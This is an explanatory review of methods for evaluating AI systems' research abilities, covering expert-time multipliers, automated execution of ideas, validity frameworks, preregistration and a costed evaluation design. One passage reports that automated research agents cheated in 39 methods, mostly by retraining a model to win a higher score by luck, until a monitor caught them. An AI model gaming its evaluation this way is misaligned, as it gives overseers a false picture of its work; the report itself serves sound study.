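The main measure is how much of this experimental computing a good researcher saves. Suppose the best expert on a task needs all 40 hours to reach a final score, and a model reaches the same score after 20 hours. The model's multiplier is 40 / 20 = 2. If the model instead ends its 40 hours with a lower score, which the expert passed after 10 hours, its multiplier is 10 / 40 = 0.25. The comparison always uses the final score of whichever attempt did worse, because the other attempt must have reached that score at some point.

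Jaffe and Sherburn ran each model six times on each task and combined the multipliers with a geometric mean, so that 2 on one task and 0.5 on another average to 1. The simple ratio stops distinguishing between models that are far above or below the experts, so the published figure for those models chains together comparisons with other models. Claude Opus 5.5 has the leading multiplier, 2.3, with an interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The interval is wide because there are only eight tasks, one of which this model refused, and because a model's multipliers often differ enormously between tasks. It is still entirely above 1, even though the baseline is the best expert attempt on each task and the model's figure averages all its runs.

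A high multiplier shows skill in choosing experiments but not in choosing the problem, because everyone receives the same task, data and scoring rule. The execution study tested almost the opposite skill, since the proposals determined what to study and the researchers could not change the method.

Real problems also rarely come with a scoring rule. Jaffe and Sherburn hid the rule in four of the tasks, and Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier on those tasks fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With only four tasks, the drop is not statistically significant, and the baseline experts could see their scores, which puts the model at a disadvantage in the comparison. The result still suggests that some of the models' advantage depends on having a clear target.

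Success also didn't require new inventions. A model with web search classified 540 of the models' solutions and found no component that was missing from the literature. The experts' solutions had none either. The best solutions mostly combined known techniques. A system could therefore do very well on TasteVal without producing the kind of novelty that reviewers looked for in the 2024 study.

The transcripts show that the experts were still ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 in one skill. The strongest experts first measured how much the score varied when they repeated the same experiment, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment.

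Researchers would need to run fewer experiments if models could predict the results. Jaffe and Sherburn gave models the descriptions of 1,173 experiments, along with earlier results from the same attempts, and asked them to predict the scores. The best models' error is about halfway between that of a naive forecast, which repeats the last score, and the smallest error that random variation allows, so running the experiment still provides a lot of information.

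### Automated execution

An average expert attempt in TasteVal cost about $9,100, while one by Opus 5.5 cost $282, including the coding agent. This saving makes it practical to have models carry out ideas as well as propose them.

*The Alien Space of Science*, first posted in March 2026, carried out 40 ideas about language models. Ten came from its own program, which looks for combinations of known concepts that fit together but that few current researchers seem likely to propose. Claude and Gemini each chose ten combinations, and the other ten were random. An automated system refined each idea, ran small experiments and wrote a short report. A model judge then compared pairs of reports without being told which method had produced each idea.

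| Source of the ideas | Average human rating of the idea | Average rank of the report (1 is best, 0 worst) |
|---|---|---|
| The new program | 4.03 | 0.63 |
| Claude | 4.03 | 0.57 |
| Gemini | 3.68 | 0.50 |
| Random combinations | 3.75 | 0.30 |

The random combinations looked about as good as Gemini's before the system carried them out but did worst afterward. Only eight of the ten led to a finished report. With ten ideas from each source, an average rank has a standard error of about 0.09, so the order of the top three could easily be due to chance.

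The reports did not always test the original ideas. Two of Claude's ten ideas were about how models work internally, but eight of its ten reports were, because the system kept steering the ideas towards this familiar subject as it refined them. When an idea changed in this way, the report's rank partly reflects a different idea from the one people rated. The execution study avoided this problem by forbidding changes to the method.

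In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner reported a larger test at Anthropic in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. They chose ten kinds of bad behaviour in language models that existing tests can measure, such as deception, giving in to jailbreaks, and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief). For each behaviour, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. The agents proposed ways to train a small model out of the behaviour, ran each for about 30 minutes on a single processor, and read one another's results before trying again.

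A method's score on each test was the share of the possible improvement it achieved. If a model scored 0.6 before training and 0.7 after, out of a maximum of 1, the method had achieved a quarter of the possible improvement. Chen and colleagues combined the scores from three to five tests using a geometric mean, which is zero if any test shows no improvement. They also disqualified methods that made the model clearly worse at general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.

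For comparison, 28 researchers with experience in AI safety proposed 30 methods for seven of the ten behaviours, spending up to eight hours on each. The agents' best method beat the best human proposal on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours.

The agents had two large advantages. They could learn from their results, whereas Chen and colleagues ran each researcher's proposal as written, with no chance for its author to improve it. The agents also got many more attempts. Their best method was the highest scorer of about 150, whereas there were on average about four human proposals per behaviour. If 150 methods were equally good and their scores differed only by chance, the highest would typically be about 2.6 standard deviations above the average. With a measurement error of 3 points, chance alone would add nearly 8 points to the top score. Some agents tried to exploit this. A monitor caught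 agents cheating in 39 methods, and in 26 of those the agent had trained the same model again in the hope of getting a higher score by luck.

Chance does not explain all of the agents' success, because the top method for each of the ten behaviours also improved the model on a further test the agents had never seen. But this improvement is measured against the untrained model, not against the researchers' proposals. Chen and colleagues take their study as evidence for a division of labour in which people choose what to measure, agents search for promising methods, and people refine them. They do not consider it a direct comparison between people and agents.

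How well models compare with people also depends on which people they are compared with. Si, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, had models propose improvements to two training programs, run them, and use the results to propose better ones. On a mathematics task that had also been a university assignment, the models' best result was 69.4% correct, against 68.8% for the best student. On the other task, training a small language model as fast as possible, the models cut the time from 35.9 minutes to 19.7, but the best entry on a public leaderboard for the same task took 2.1 minutes.

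### When a failed project hides a good idea

A project can fail because the idea was bad or because someone carried it out badly. In the 2026 study by Si and colleagues, Claude 4.5 Sonnet proposed 50 ideas for the mathematics task. When Claude wrote the code, 84% of them produced a valid result, but when GPT-5 wrote it, only 42% did. At least 21 ideas that worked with Claude's code therefore failed with GPT-5's. On the speed task, the figures were 90% and 78%. An evaluator who counted every failed run as a bad idea would have judged Claude's ideas very differently depending on which model wrote the code.

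A simple example shows how often good ideas could be rejected because of failed attempts. Suppose that 30 of 100 ideas are good, that a good idea succeeds whenever someone carries it out properly, and that a bad one never does. If a third of all attempts fail for reasons unrelated to the idea, 20 good ideas succeed, and the other 10 fail along with the 70 bad ones. One in eight of the failed ideas is therefore good. A second, independent attempt at all 80 would succeed for six or seven of those ten. At 100 hours per attempt, that would take 8,000 hours of skilled work, so repeating failed projects is much more realistic when models do the work. A different model should write the code the second time, because the same one may repeat its mistake.

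A program that runs with an unsuitable setting can make a good method look useless, and this is harder to detect than a crash. One safeguard is to put a method known to work through the same process. If it fails too, the process is at fault. In the execution study, only one researcher carried out each idea, so there is no way to tell how much of an idea's final score reflects that person's skill. Random assignment should balance skill between the two groups on average, but it does not make any single idea's score reliable.

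Scoring rules can also make a fixable problem count as a complete failure. In the study by Chen and colleagues, a human proposal scored zero if it harmed the model's general abilities, however much it improved the behaviour. An agent with the same problem could weaken the training slightly and try again. The best human proposal against deception described such an adjustment. Both it and the agents' best method worked mainly by training the model to give the same honest answer under pressure as without it. In that case, at least, the agents' lead came from refinements rather than a different idea.

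Chen and colleagues also had agents start from the researchers' proposals and improve them in 30 runs. These runs reached about the same scores as 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. The agents could abandon a proposal after a fair try, so the result doesn't show that all the starting ideas were equally good. But it suggests that when results come back quickly, the starting idea matters less than the hundred or so attempts that follow.

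Judging ideas by their results can also favour ideas that are easy to carry out. An ambitious idea that fails half the time for technical reasons looks worse by this measure than a modest one that always runs. In another experiment, Si and colleagues trained a model to propose ideas and rewarded it according to how well the ideas performed. The average result improved but the best did not, because the model settled on a few simple ideas that were easy to program.

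In ordinary research, people change an idea when the first attempt fails. Li and Chen (2026), in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories*, argue that the idea in a published paper is rarely the one the project started with. They collected early versions of 26 ideas and paired the version the researchers went on to carry out with a rewrite by a model that had tested nothing. A model judge that saw the texts but no results preferred the researchers' version overall in 13 cases and the untested rewrite in 10, and gave inconsistent answers in the other three. Forbidding changes to the method, as the execution study did, allows a fair comparison of ideas as first written, but it may undervalue an idea whose first version fails in an instructive way.

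In *The Ideation Bottleneck*, Li (2026) tried to distinguish the two causes by scoring ideas and execution separately. Li compared 912 economics papers that AI systems had produced from start to finish with 41 human papers from two leading journals. Two trained judges scored a short summary of each paper's idea, and another model scored the execution. The human papers led by 2.23 standard deviations on ideas and by 0.90 on execution. Li attributes 71% of the quality gap to ideas, a figure obtained by dividing 2.23 by the sum of the two leads.

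That percentage is less informative than it looks. The judges of ideas had learned from the prestige of the journals that published papers, and every human paper came from a prestigious journal, so the comparison favoured the human ideas. The percentage also depends on measurement noise. More random error in the execution scores shrinks the execution gap when it is expressed in standard deviations, so a larger share of the total gap is attributed to ideas. To measure how much of the gap comes from ideas, someone would have to give human ideas to the AI systems and the systems' ideas to human economists, and compare all four combinations.

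## What a written method would have to specify

Careful rating can prevent misreadings of a proposal, but some of the disagreements in TASTE showed that it can't settle how much originality should count. A written method therefore has to define a good output before it specifies how to score one.

### From a broad concept to a score

Social scientists have the same problem with concepts such as democracy and ideology, which nobody can observe directly and people define differently. *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) proposes that AI evaluators borrow Adcock and Collier's 2001 framework, which has four levels. The *background concept* is everything people mean by a term. The *systematised concept* is one explicit definition, with the observable features to record (the *indicators*) and a rule for combining them.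 The *measurement instruments* are the tools that produce scores, such as rubrics and rater instructions, and the *measurements* are the scores themselves.

Here is one way to apply the framework to "a good research idea".

| Level | Example |
|---|---|
| Background concept | Original, important, likely to work, cheap, elegant, instructive even if it fails |
| Systematised concept | A doctoral student could test the idea in three months, and the result would change what specialists do next. The indicators are difference from the closest earlier paper, practicality, value if it works, and value if it fails. The weakest of the four decides the overall score. |
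| Instruments | A literature search, a rubric from 1 to 5 for each indicator, and three specialists per idea |
| Measurements | 4, 3, 4 and 2, so 2 overall |

Averaging the same four scores would give 3.25. Using the lowest score instead implies that strengths can't make up for a serious weakness. Someone who funds risky research could object to that rule, or to the three-month limit, without knowing anything about language models. Wallach and colleagues see this as a main advantage of writing the definition down separately. They find that AI researchers often go straight from the background concept to an instrument, which leaves raters to supply their own definitions. This may be why overall scores in the 2024 ideation study correlated strongly with excitement and barely with feasibility.

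The framework also lists seven kinds of evidence that a score is valid.

| Validity | What to check for a score of research ideas |
|---|---|
| Face | Do specialists find the definition and rubric reasonable? |
| Content | Do the indicators cover what matters and nothing else? |
| Convergent | Does another instrument, such as pairwise comparison, give similar results? |
| Discriminant | Are the scores unrelated to irrelevant qualities, such as length? |
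| Hypothesis | Do the scores confirm known facts, such as that a planted flaw makes a proposal worse? |
| Predictive | Do high-scoring ideas do better when someone carries them out? |
| Consequential | What happens to a field if funders use the score? |

Discriminant validity can fail in surprising ways: Wallach and colleagues mention that some scores for mathematical reasoning correlate with how often particular numbers appear in a model's training data. For research ideas, predictive validity is the most important kind and the hardest to show. In the execution study, scores for the written proposals barely predicted which projects would turn out well. Wallach and colleagues add that evaluators must recheck validity whenever they use an instrument in a new setting. For example, a rubric that works for ideas about prompting may not work for ideas about laboratory biology.

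### How existing benchmarks measure up

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, had 29 experts review papers on 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Of these papers, 78.2% defined what they were measuring, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested. Only 53.4% of the papers gave evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to, 32.4% included a comparison with people, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models.

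These percentages are approximate. When two experts reviewed the same 46 papers, their average agreement was moderate, with a chance-corrected coefficient of 0.52. The review also left out benchmarks that companies released without publishing at these conferences.

At least part of the scoring in 81.3% of these benchmarks compared replies with an exact answer, which evaluations of research ideas lack. Only 17.1% used a model judge and 13.0% used human ratings, the two methods that evaluators of ideas mostly rely on. A vague definition does more damage with those methods because each rater can interpret it differently.

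### Ten choices to make before seeing any output

| Choice | What to write down | Error it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The exact sentence the study will test | Picking the conclusion that the results happen to favour |
| Prompts | The kind of request studied and how to sample it | Choosing prompts that suit one model |
| Baseline | Who else does the task, with how much time and how many attempts | Crediting a model with what anyone could have done |
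| Blinding and format | Who removes the names, and the template and length limit | Rating the source or the style |
| Rubric | What each score means, with examples | Raters using private definitions |
| Raters | Their number and expertise, and how to handle disagreement | Presenting one person's taste as a finding |
| Sample size | The number of prompts and the smallest difference they can detect | Mistaking noise for a difference, or a weak test for a tie |
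| Analysis plan | The unit of analysis, the main test and the rules for exclusions | Trying analyses until one is significant |
| Follow-up | Which ideas to carry out and when forecasts resolve | Treating a good impression as success |
| Publication | A commitment to release every output and score | Showing only the best results |

A written method would have to specify the claim its results are meant to support, and the survey by Zhang and colleagues offers a useful scale for this. At the first level, an output merely looks plausible. At the second it passes a specified check, at the third it shows competence in the recorded steps, at the fourth it matches the judgements or meets the needs of a defined group of people, and at the fifth it contributes to science. Most of the studies they classify are at the second level, and they treat the fifth as a goal for future evaluations. Blind ratings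 of proposals can reach the fourth level at best, so they can support the claim that specialists in a field prefer model A's proposals, but not the claim that model A's ideas advance the field.

If an evaluator adjusts the prompts or settings while looking at replies, the final test needs fresh prompts. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026) suggests setting aside two to five items for exploration and, as a rule of thumb, 70–80% for tuning and 20–30% for the final result. With 60 prompts, that would leave only 12 to 18 for the final result, so a small study does better to practise on a few extra prompts and keep tuning to a minimum.

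A written method has to specify the number of attempts in the baseline because extra attempts can change a result substantially. Zhang and colleagues cite a test on past data-science competitions in which the model o1-preview reached medal level in 16.9% of single attempts. With eight attempts per competition, it reached medal level at least once in 34.1% of the competitions. A fair comparison gives people and models the same number of attempts, or at least reports how many each had.

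A good rubric describes something a rater can look for. In Liu and colleagues' study of physics project plans, a plan earned the top score for resources only if it precisely specified the datasets, software, AI tools and computing it needed. *Into the Unknown* (2026) used rubrics written before scientists had read any of the AI-generated papers under review. The rubrics matched the scientists' verdicts in all 41 judgements of whether a paper had followed the requested direction, but they missed many criticisms that required taste, such as one scientist's complaint that a paper told no story. *Into the Unknown* therefore recommends using rubrics to check necessary conditions and experts to judge scientific merit.

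When raters disagree, researchers can combine several experts' scores into one, as in the Consensual Assessment Technique that Shahhosseini and colleagues describe. This works if the differences are mostly noise. If the experts belong to two camps, the average may match nobody's opinion, and Bean and colleagues advise considering the whole spread of ratings. Paired discussion can help show whether a disagreement is noise or a real difference of opinion.

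### Preregistration

*Preregistration* means publishing the hypotheses, methods and analysis plan before collecting data. Psychologists adopted it after many findings failed to replicate. In one large project that repeated earlier studies, 97% of the original studies had reported significant results, but only 36% of the repeat studies did.

Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, argues that experiments on language models need preregistration even more, because trying another prompt or model takes seconds and costs pennies. As a demonstration, Vaccaro tested whether models' estimates are pulled towards a number they have just seen, an effect called anchoring. Across 2,430 combinations of model, wording and other reasonable choices, the results ranged from strong anchoring to the reverse. A researcher could have picked three models to support either conclusion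 and presented their results as a consistent pattern.

Vaccaro's template has researchers report the exact prompts and model versions, the instructions for any model judge, the rule for handling refusals, and how many prompts and models they tried beforehand. Trying fifteen wordings isn't misconduct, but readers need to know about it because the researcher may have chosen the one that gave the expected result.

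Criteria written in ordinary language are easy to reinterpret after an inconvenient result. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) describes a way to prevent this. Before generating any data, the researchers put their predictions, pass marks, prompts and scoring programs in a file with a public record of every change. If they later found a flaw in a criterion, they left the original file unchanged. This is especially useful for evaluating research ideas, because nearly all the criteria are in ordinary language.

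Fixing the plan before the model exists is an even stronger safeguard. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) tried its methods on 14 models and registered the plan on 25 March 2026. It then applied the plan to six models released later. Only the first of these, Grok 4.20, counted as the main test, which ruled out picking the most favourable of the six.

Preregistration doesn't guarantee that researchers follow the plan. *IatroBench* (2026), a medical benchmark, includes a table comparing its registered plan with what happened. The researchers used pilot data they had planned to exclude. They had also promised to revise one scoring prompt if its agreement with physicians was too low, but they never checked the agreement. Because the plan was public, readers can see these departures and decide how much they matter.

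*Reproducibility* (2025) reports that preregistration can make projects longer and more stressful, although researchers who have used it generally recommend it. The paper also reports that AI conferences and journals do not require preregistration.

### Codes that cover part of the problem

*EAIRA* (Cappello, Madireddy and colleagues, 2025) describes one of the broadest methods, from Argonne National Laboratory in the United States. It combines multiple-choice and open-ended questions with "lab-style" and "field-style" experiments. In a lab-style experiment, an expert works through a real research problem by giving several models the same prompts and comparing their replies with what a human assistant would do. The first three experiments took about 20 hours and produced some 250 pages of material. Field-style experiments collect ordinary conversations between researchers and models. At one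 session that produced 180 conversations, only 21% of the researchers rated the model's solutions as notably novel.

EAIRA covers realistic prompts and detailed records, and its later lab-style experiments define every score level. Some of its problems had no known solution, so it also touches on hard questions. But each lab-style experiment relied on one expert, and the method includes no blinding, no rule for sample size and no later check on whether an idea worked. Its seven research tasks do not include field forecasts.

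Pencharz and colleagues describe the UK AI Security Institute's long-form tasks, in which a model judge scores answers repeatedly using a detailed rubric. For each task, two experts also check five answers chosen at random from those the judge considered workable. This check can show how often the judge approves bad answers, but not how often it rejects good ones. Pencharz and colleagues acknowledge that they have no expert baseline and do not know whether high scores predict success in a laboratory. The tasks require instructions for achieving a stated goal, so they test neither novelty nor forecasting.

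Official guidance mostly concerns automated tests. Guidance from the International Network, which brings together nine countries and the European Union, covers objectives, sample size, checks on model judges and record-keeping, but not how to build a new evaluation, how to interpret results, or assessments that need experts. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which introduces a draft from January 2026, also covers analysis and reporting, but only for automated benchmarks. Neither provides a procedure for blind ratings of proposals.

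*What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation ministry (ISED), recommends that evaluators report their purpose, method, model settings, uncertainty and any conflicts of interest. It also recommends keeping some test material private so that later models can't train on it. An evaluator of research ideas can follow this advice and still publish all the prompts and outputs from a finished study by reserving unused prompts for the next one.

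A NIST draft from August 2026 comes closer to what these three tasks need. According to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026), it gives organisations a four-stage method for building their own evaluations. An organisation would still have to decide what makes a research idea good.

### The ten-prompt evaluation, redesigned

Suppose the evaluator in the invented example now has a proper budget and wants to compare models A and B in AI safety research. She registers her plan and asks 30 researchers for requests they would really put to a model. She randomly draws two requests for ideas and two hard questions from each researcher, one question with an answer someone could check and one with an answer specialists dispute. Each model answers each request once, with the same settings, and a refusal counts as a loss or a wrong answer.

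For each of the 60 requests for research ideas, model A, model B and a researcher each write a 300-word proposal using the same template. The researchers get three hours per proposal and never work on their own requests. A third model rewrites all the proposals in one style, and an assistant checks that the content hasn't changed. Someone then spends half an hour per proposal looking for the closest earlier paper. Three specialists who have written none of the proposals rank the set separately, using the rubric and the search results.

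The main result is the number of requests for which most of the specialists prefer A to B. It is statistically significant if one model wins at least 39 of the 60 requests. If specialists would prefer one model on 70% of all such requests, the study has a little over an 80% chance of detecting that preference. The plan labels comparisons with the researchers' proposals as secondary.

For the follow-up, she randomly picks ten of the requests in advance. Where the ideas can be tested on a computer, two different coding agents carry out all 30 ideas for those requests, and a person checks each run. With 30 ideas, a correlation between ratings and results has to reach about 0.36 to be significant, so the follow-up can detect only a fairly strong relationship.

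She replaces the open-ended requests for forecasts with 450 questions, ten on each of 45 developments in the field, with deadlines after three, six and twelve months. Software drafts the questions, and she checks their wording and resolution rules before either model sees them. Both models get the same saved search results. As baselines, she uses the past frequency of similar events and five specialists' forecasts on 50 of the questions.

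Under the spread and correlation assumed in the earlier sample-size example, the 450 questions provide as much information as about 160 independent ones. That is enough to detect a Brier score difference of about 0.033, but too few to reliably detect a smaller one. The comparison also does not measure how well the models explain the field's direction.

*Hard questions.* Two specialists separately check each answer to the 30 checkable questions and mark it correct, wrong or undecided. A third person settles disagreements. The author hides ten extra answers with known errors among the 60 to measure how often the checkers miss a mistake.

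A specialist also writes a baseline answer to each of the 30 disputed questions. Two graders from each camp score whether each answer gets the facts right, represents both sides fairly, reasons validly and identifies the assumption that divides the camps. They give no marks for the conclusion. The author reports each camp's scores separately.

The table estimates the human work. Times for tasks such as rating and searching are assumptions that a practice run should test.

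| Work | Amount | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers write proposals | 60 × 3 hours | 180 |
| Search for earlier papers | 180 × 30 minutes | 90 |
| Specialists rank proposals | 60 × 3 raters × 30 minutes | 90 |
| Check the automated trials | 60 × 1 hour | 60 |
| Check forecasting questions | 450 × 5 minutes | 38 |
| Specialists make forecasts | 5 × 50 × 5 minutes | 21 |
| Verify a sample of outcomes | 100 × 13 minutes | 22 |
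| Check answers to checkable questions | 70 × 2 checkers × 45 minutes | 105 |
| Specialists answer disputed questions | 30 × 2 hours | 60 |
| Grade answers to disputed questions | 90 × 4 graders × 15 minutes | 90 |
| Planning, practice run and analysis | | 100 |
| Total | | 856 |

This is a large project, but it needs only about a fifth of the roughly 4,400 hours that researchers spent carrying out the 43 ideas in the execution study. Dropping the researchers' proposals would save the most time, but then the study could no longer compare the models with people.

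### A version for a few dozen outputs

A small team should study one task instead of spreading 36 outputs over three. For ideas, it could give both models the same 18 requests, keep the blinding and the literature search, and have three specialists compare each pair of proposals. At 20 minutes per comparison and half an hour per search, this takes 36 hours, plus about ten for preparation.

One model would have to win at least 14 of the 18 comparisons for a significant result. The study would detect a true preference rate of 85% nearly nine times in ten, but a rate of 70% only a third of the time. With 11 wins against 7, the team can report the count but can't claim that one model is better or that the two are equally good.

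The team can also describe the kinds of failure it found and publish examples. If the team finds no copied method among one model's 18 ideas, the 95% Wilson interval for the copying rate still extends to 18%, and the true rate could be higher if the search missed sources. Without a human baseline or any follow-up, the team can't say whether the models match researchers or whether the ideas would work.

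Eighteen forecasting questions are far too few to rank two models. The team can check the probabilities for consistency, store them, and add more questions later. For hard questions, the team can report which answers passed checking and what was wrong with the others, but it should not turn these results into a ranking.

### Should anyone fix a standard now?

One objection is that an early standard could make a poor proxy permanent. The International Network warns that automating scoring can favour qualities that are easy for a machine to score over the ones people care about. For example, an official method for research ideas might reward closeness to later papers because software can compute it easily. Once many results used that score, researchers would be reluctant to give it up.

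Developers can also optimise for a standard score. Suppose a score has a correlation of 0.3 with an idea's real quality, and a developer generates 100 ideas and submits the one that scores highest. If both quantities follow a bell curve, that idea will score about 2.5 standard deviations above average, but its expected quality will be only 0.3 × 2.5 = 0.75 standard deviations above average. Training a model directly on the score could widen the gap, because the model may learn to write proposals that score well for the wrong reasons. ISED similarly warns that rigid reporting standards could encourage gaming or limit innovation.

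A standard may also suit only the field that produced it. The three-month limit in the example definition makes sense for prompting experiments but would exclude many good ideas in mathematics or ecology. Most of the evidence on rating ideas comes from research on AI, so a standard written today would probably reflect that field's habits.

These are good reasons not to adopt a single official score, but much weaker reasons not to standardise what evaluators have to disclose. Clinical trials offer a precedent in ClinicalTrials.gov, a registry that opened in 2000 and now has more than half a million entries. Cancer and depression researchers measure different outcomes in their trials, but both can state in advance which outcomes they will measure. Evaluators of research ideas could likewise all record the same ten choices while each field sets its own rubric.

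Delaying a written method doesn't prevent poor proxies from spreading. In the review by Bean and colleagues, 42.6% of benchmarks reused data from earlier ones. Researchers copy whatever is available, so a popular test can become a standard without anyone checking its validity. A written protocol with a version number and a planned review date would be easier to correct than an informal habit. Using new prompts in each round would also make it harder to train for the test.

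Evaluators could agree now on what to record and publish. They should wait to adopt a common score for ideas until someone has shown, in more than one field, that the score predicts the results of carrying out those ideas.
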